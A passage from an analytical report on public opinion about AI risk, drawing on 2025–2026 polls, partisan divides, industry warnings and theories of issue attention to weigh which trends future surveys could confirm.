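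Data centres gave people another reason to object to AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. Research!America (2026) found that the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its potential rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, but the risks it mentioned were lost jobs, lost privacy and misuse of data. Americans could therefore have become much more negative about AI without being persuaded that it might kill them.

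Anger about AI has also grown, from 19% of Americans in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). People are usually angry at someone, so this could be an early sign that they see AI as unfair, the judgement associated with high priority in Friedman's survey. The Rutgers survey doesn't show whom they blame.

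### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the warnings came from inside the AI companies, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed.

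A POLITICO poll from 13–15 September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles cites the poll in concluding that the week moved public opinion, but there was no earlier reading to compare it with, so it doesn't show whether the figure had changed since August.

Quinnipiac University Poll comes closer to a real test. It repeated its question about harm in daily life later that month and described the result, 53%, as little changed from March. The insiders' warnings evidently did not greatly raise general concern about AI. They may still have raised fear of extinction. In the poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Quinnipiac had no earlier figure for comparison. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the same week, so the effect may have differed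 between countries or questions.

### How to tell the causes apart

Pollsters did not design any of these series to separate the effects of campaigns from those of other causes. The randomised message tests show that a warning can raise concern for a few minutes, but they don't show whether enough people saw the real campaigns to change national opinion.

Geography offers one way to find out. The Future of Life Institute began its 2026 advertisements in five states, so researchers could compare changes in opinion there with changes elsewhere. Campaigners tend to choose states where opinion or politics is already promising, so it would be better to pick the television markets at random. The surveys would also need to be large. Suppose half the public is concerned and the advertisements add three percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need:

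people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance, the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.25 is the variance in answers when opinion is evenly split. Pew's whole national sample in June 2026 was 3,488 people.

If a sudden event happens during a poll, such as a researcher's resignation or an accident caused by an AI system, pollsters can estimate its effect by comparing people interviewed the day before with those interviewed the day after. This comparison works poorly for campaigns that build up over months.

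A campaign about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than fear of unemployment, so comparing the two can help show whether a campaign had an effect. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose between March and June 2025, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Job fears therefore don't explain the rise very well. Neither do the largest recent campaigns, because MIRI's book appeared in September 2025 and the advertisements came after that.

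### A new divide between the parties

In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023 but seven points less concerned by 2026. The gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's surveys also shifted by 20 points, but only because liberals' answers changed, whereas both parties' answers changed in Pew's. Perhaps some Republicans became more comfortable with AI in daily life without changing their minds about extinction.

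Party politics is a plausible cause. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favourable view of them two years later. It links the change to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. In September 2026 President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon began calling such fears a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Even voters who knew nothing else about AI could infer each side's position from these events.

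Trust in government changed in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about government's ability to regulate AI. They may simply distrust the people now in charge.

The timing doesn't prove that the administration caused the divide, because part of the fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 may have come before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some evidence suggests that the divide is still small. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern in October 2025, though its small sample could have missed a modest one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which compares its results with a 2022 survey, says AI is not a polarised issue.

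The size of the partisan gap depends a lot on the question. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In a poll from 18–21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That 24-point gap is less than half the gap on whether climate change is likely to do serious economic damage.

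Voters also don't clearly regard AI as a Democratic issue. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll that September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it.

### Why attention rises and fades

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental politics by the economist Anthony Downs, set out the best-known theory of how issues gain and lose public attention. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists for some time before the public notices it. A dramatic event then alarms people, and they become eager to solve it. Gradually they realise what they would have to give up, including benefits that many of them get from whatever causes the problem. They lose interest and another issue takes over, though the original problem still gets somewhat more attention than it did before the cycle began.

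Downs's point about costs fits AI well, because many of the people who worry about AI use it every week. COVID-19 followed his cycle more closely than AI has, since Americans stopped naming it as the country's top problem once the emergency had passed. Worry about extinction fell between April 2023 and late 2024, which looks like the start of the decline Downs described, but Pew's measure rose in 2023 and never came down. Downs's defenders could answer that he was writing about attention, not opinion, and expected some interest to last. The theory is hard to refute because it fits both a steep fall and a plateau and gives no dates for either.

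Focusing events push issues onto the agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or community, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. He found that their effect depends on organised groups. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, partly because environmental groups were ready to use it. On this view, a campaign that fails to change opinion may still be worthwhile, because it prepares people and proposals for when an accident happens.

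The Hugging Face incident met only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it.

### Do people have a limited stock of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber suggested in 2006 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more anxious about one danger makes them less anxious about others. If she is right, inflation and war can make people less worried about AI, as well as less likely to vote on it, and a campaign might have to wait until people are less worried about other things.

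YouGov found that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the share of Britons naming nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares naming other causes, including climate change (42% to 41%), hardly changed. Support for government planning rose eight points for nuclear war, to 87%, with no comparable rise for any other threat.

If people had only a fixed amount of worry, more worry about one danger should have led them to pick the other causes less often. This is only indirect evidence, because the survey asked what people thought was likely rather than what worried them. Respondents could also pick more than one cause, so those who hadn't used all their choices could add nuclear war without dropping another.

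A 2023 study of COVID-19 by Sisco, Weber and colleagues tested the idea more directly. It found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic grew, but it did not find that worry about climate change fell too. People seem able to worry about several things at once but not to think or talk about them all at the same time. This may partly explain why AI ranks high when pollsters ask about worry and low when they ask for the country's most important problem.

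### What each expectation predicts

Four expectations about AI follow from this evidence, and future polls could tell them apart.

| Expectation | Concern about AI | Gap between parties | AI as a top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady persuasion | Rises a little each year | Stays small as both sides rise | Rises slowly, after concern does |
| A visible crisis | Changes little, then jumps within weeks | Small at first | Jumps, then fades unless harm continues |
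| Party division, as with climate | Rises in one party and stalls or falls in the other | Keeps growing | Rises mostly in one party |
| High concern, low priority | Stays high or rises | Could go either way | Stays at a few per cent |

The Observatory's four surveys support the idea that the public is being steadily persuaded, but Pew's three level years count against it. Supporters of the idea could reply that Pew's question is about daily life, but they would still need to explain why worry about extinction fell after 2023 and why almost all of the recovery has been among liberals.

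Party division fits the newest figures best. National averages could stay level for years even as the two parties move apart. A campaign might then gain concerned supporters but lose the bipartisan majority that makes legislation easier. The warning sign would be a fall in Republican support for AI rules, but there was little evidence of one in October 2026, when most Republican voters still wanted stricter regulation.

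In most polls so far, people are highly concerned about AI but give it low priority, and this pattern can continue without any further change in their beliefs. The main sign that it might not last is that AI rapidly gained importance in Blue Rose Research's poll, though it still ranked in the bottom third of issues. The expectation that the pattern will continue would be wrong if the share of people naming AI rose to, say, 10% or 15% in polls that allow only one or two answers, and then stayed there.

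The effect of a crisis is the hardest to judge, because none has happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll with Jain, said he worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it took effect. The comparison suggests that AI's low ranking today may not be permanent. But it was obvious who had ended *Roe* and how that could be remedied. After an AI accident, the companies, the government and the two parties would probably dispute who was responsible and what to do about it, and people's first explanation of what had gone wrong might depend on whom they already trusted.
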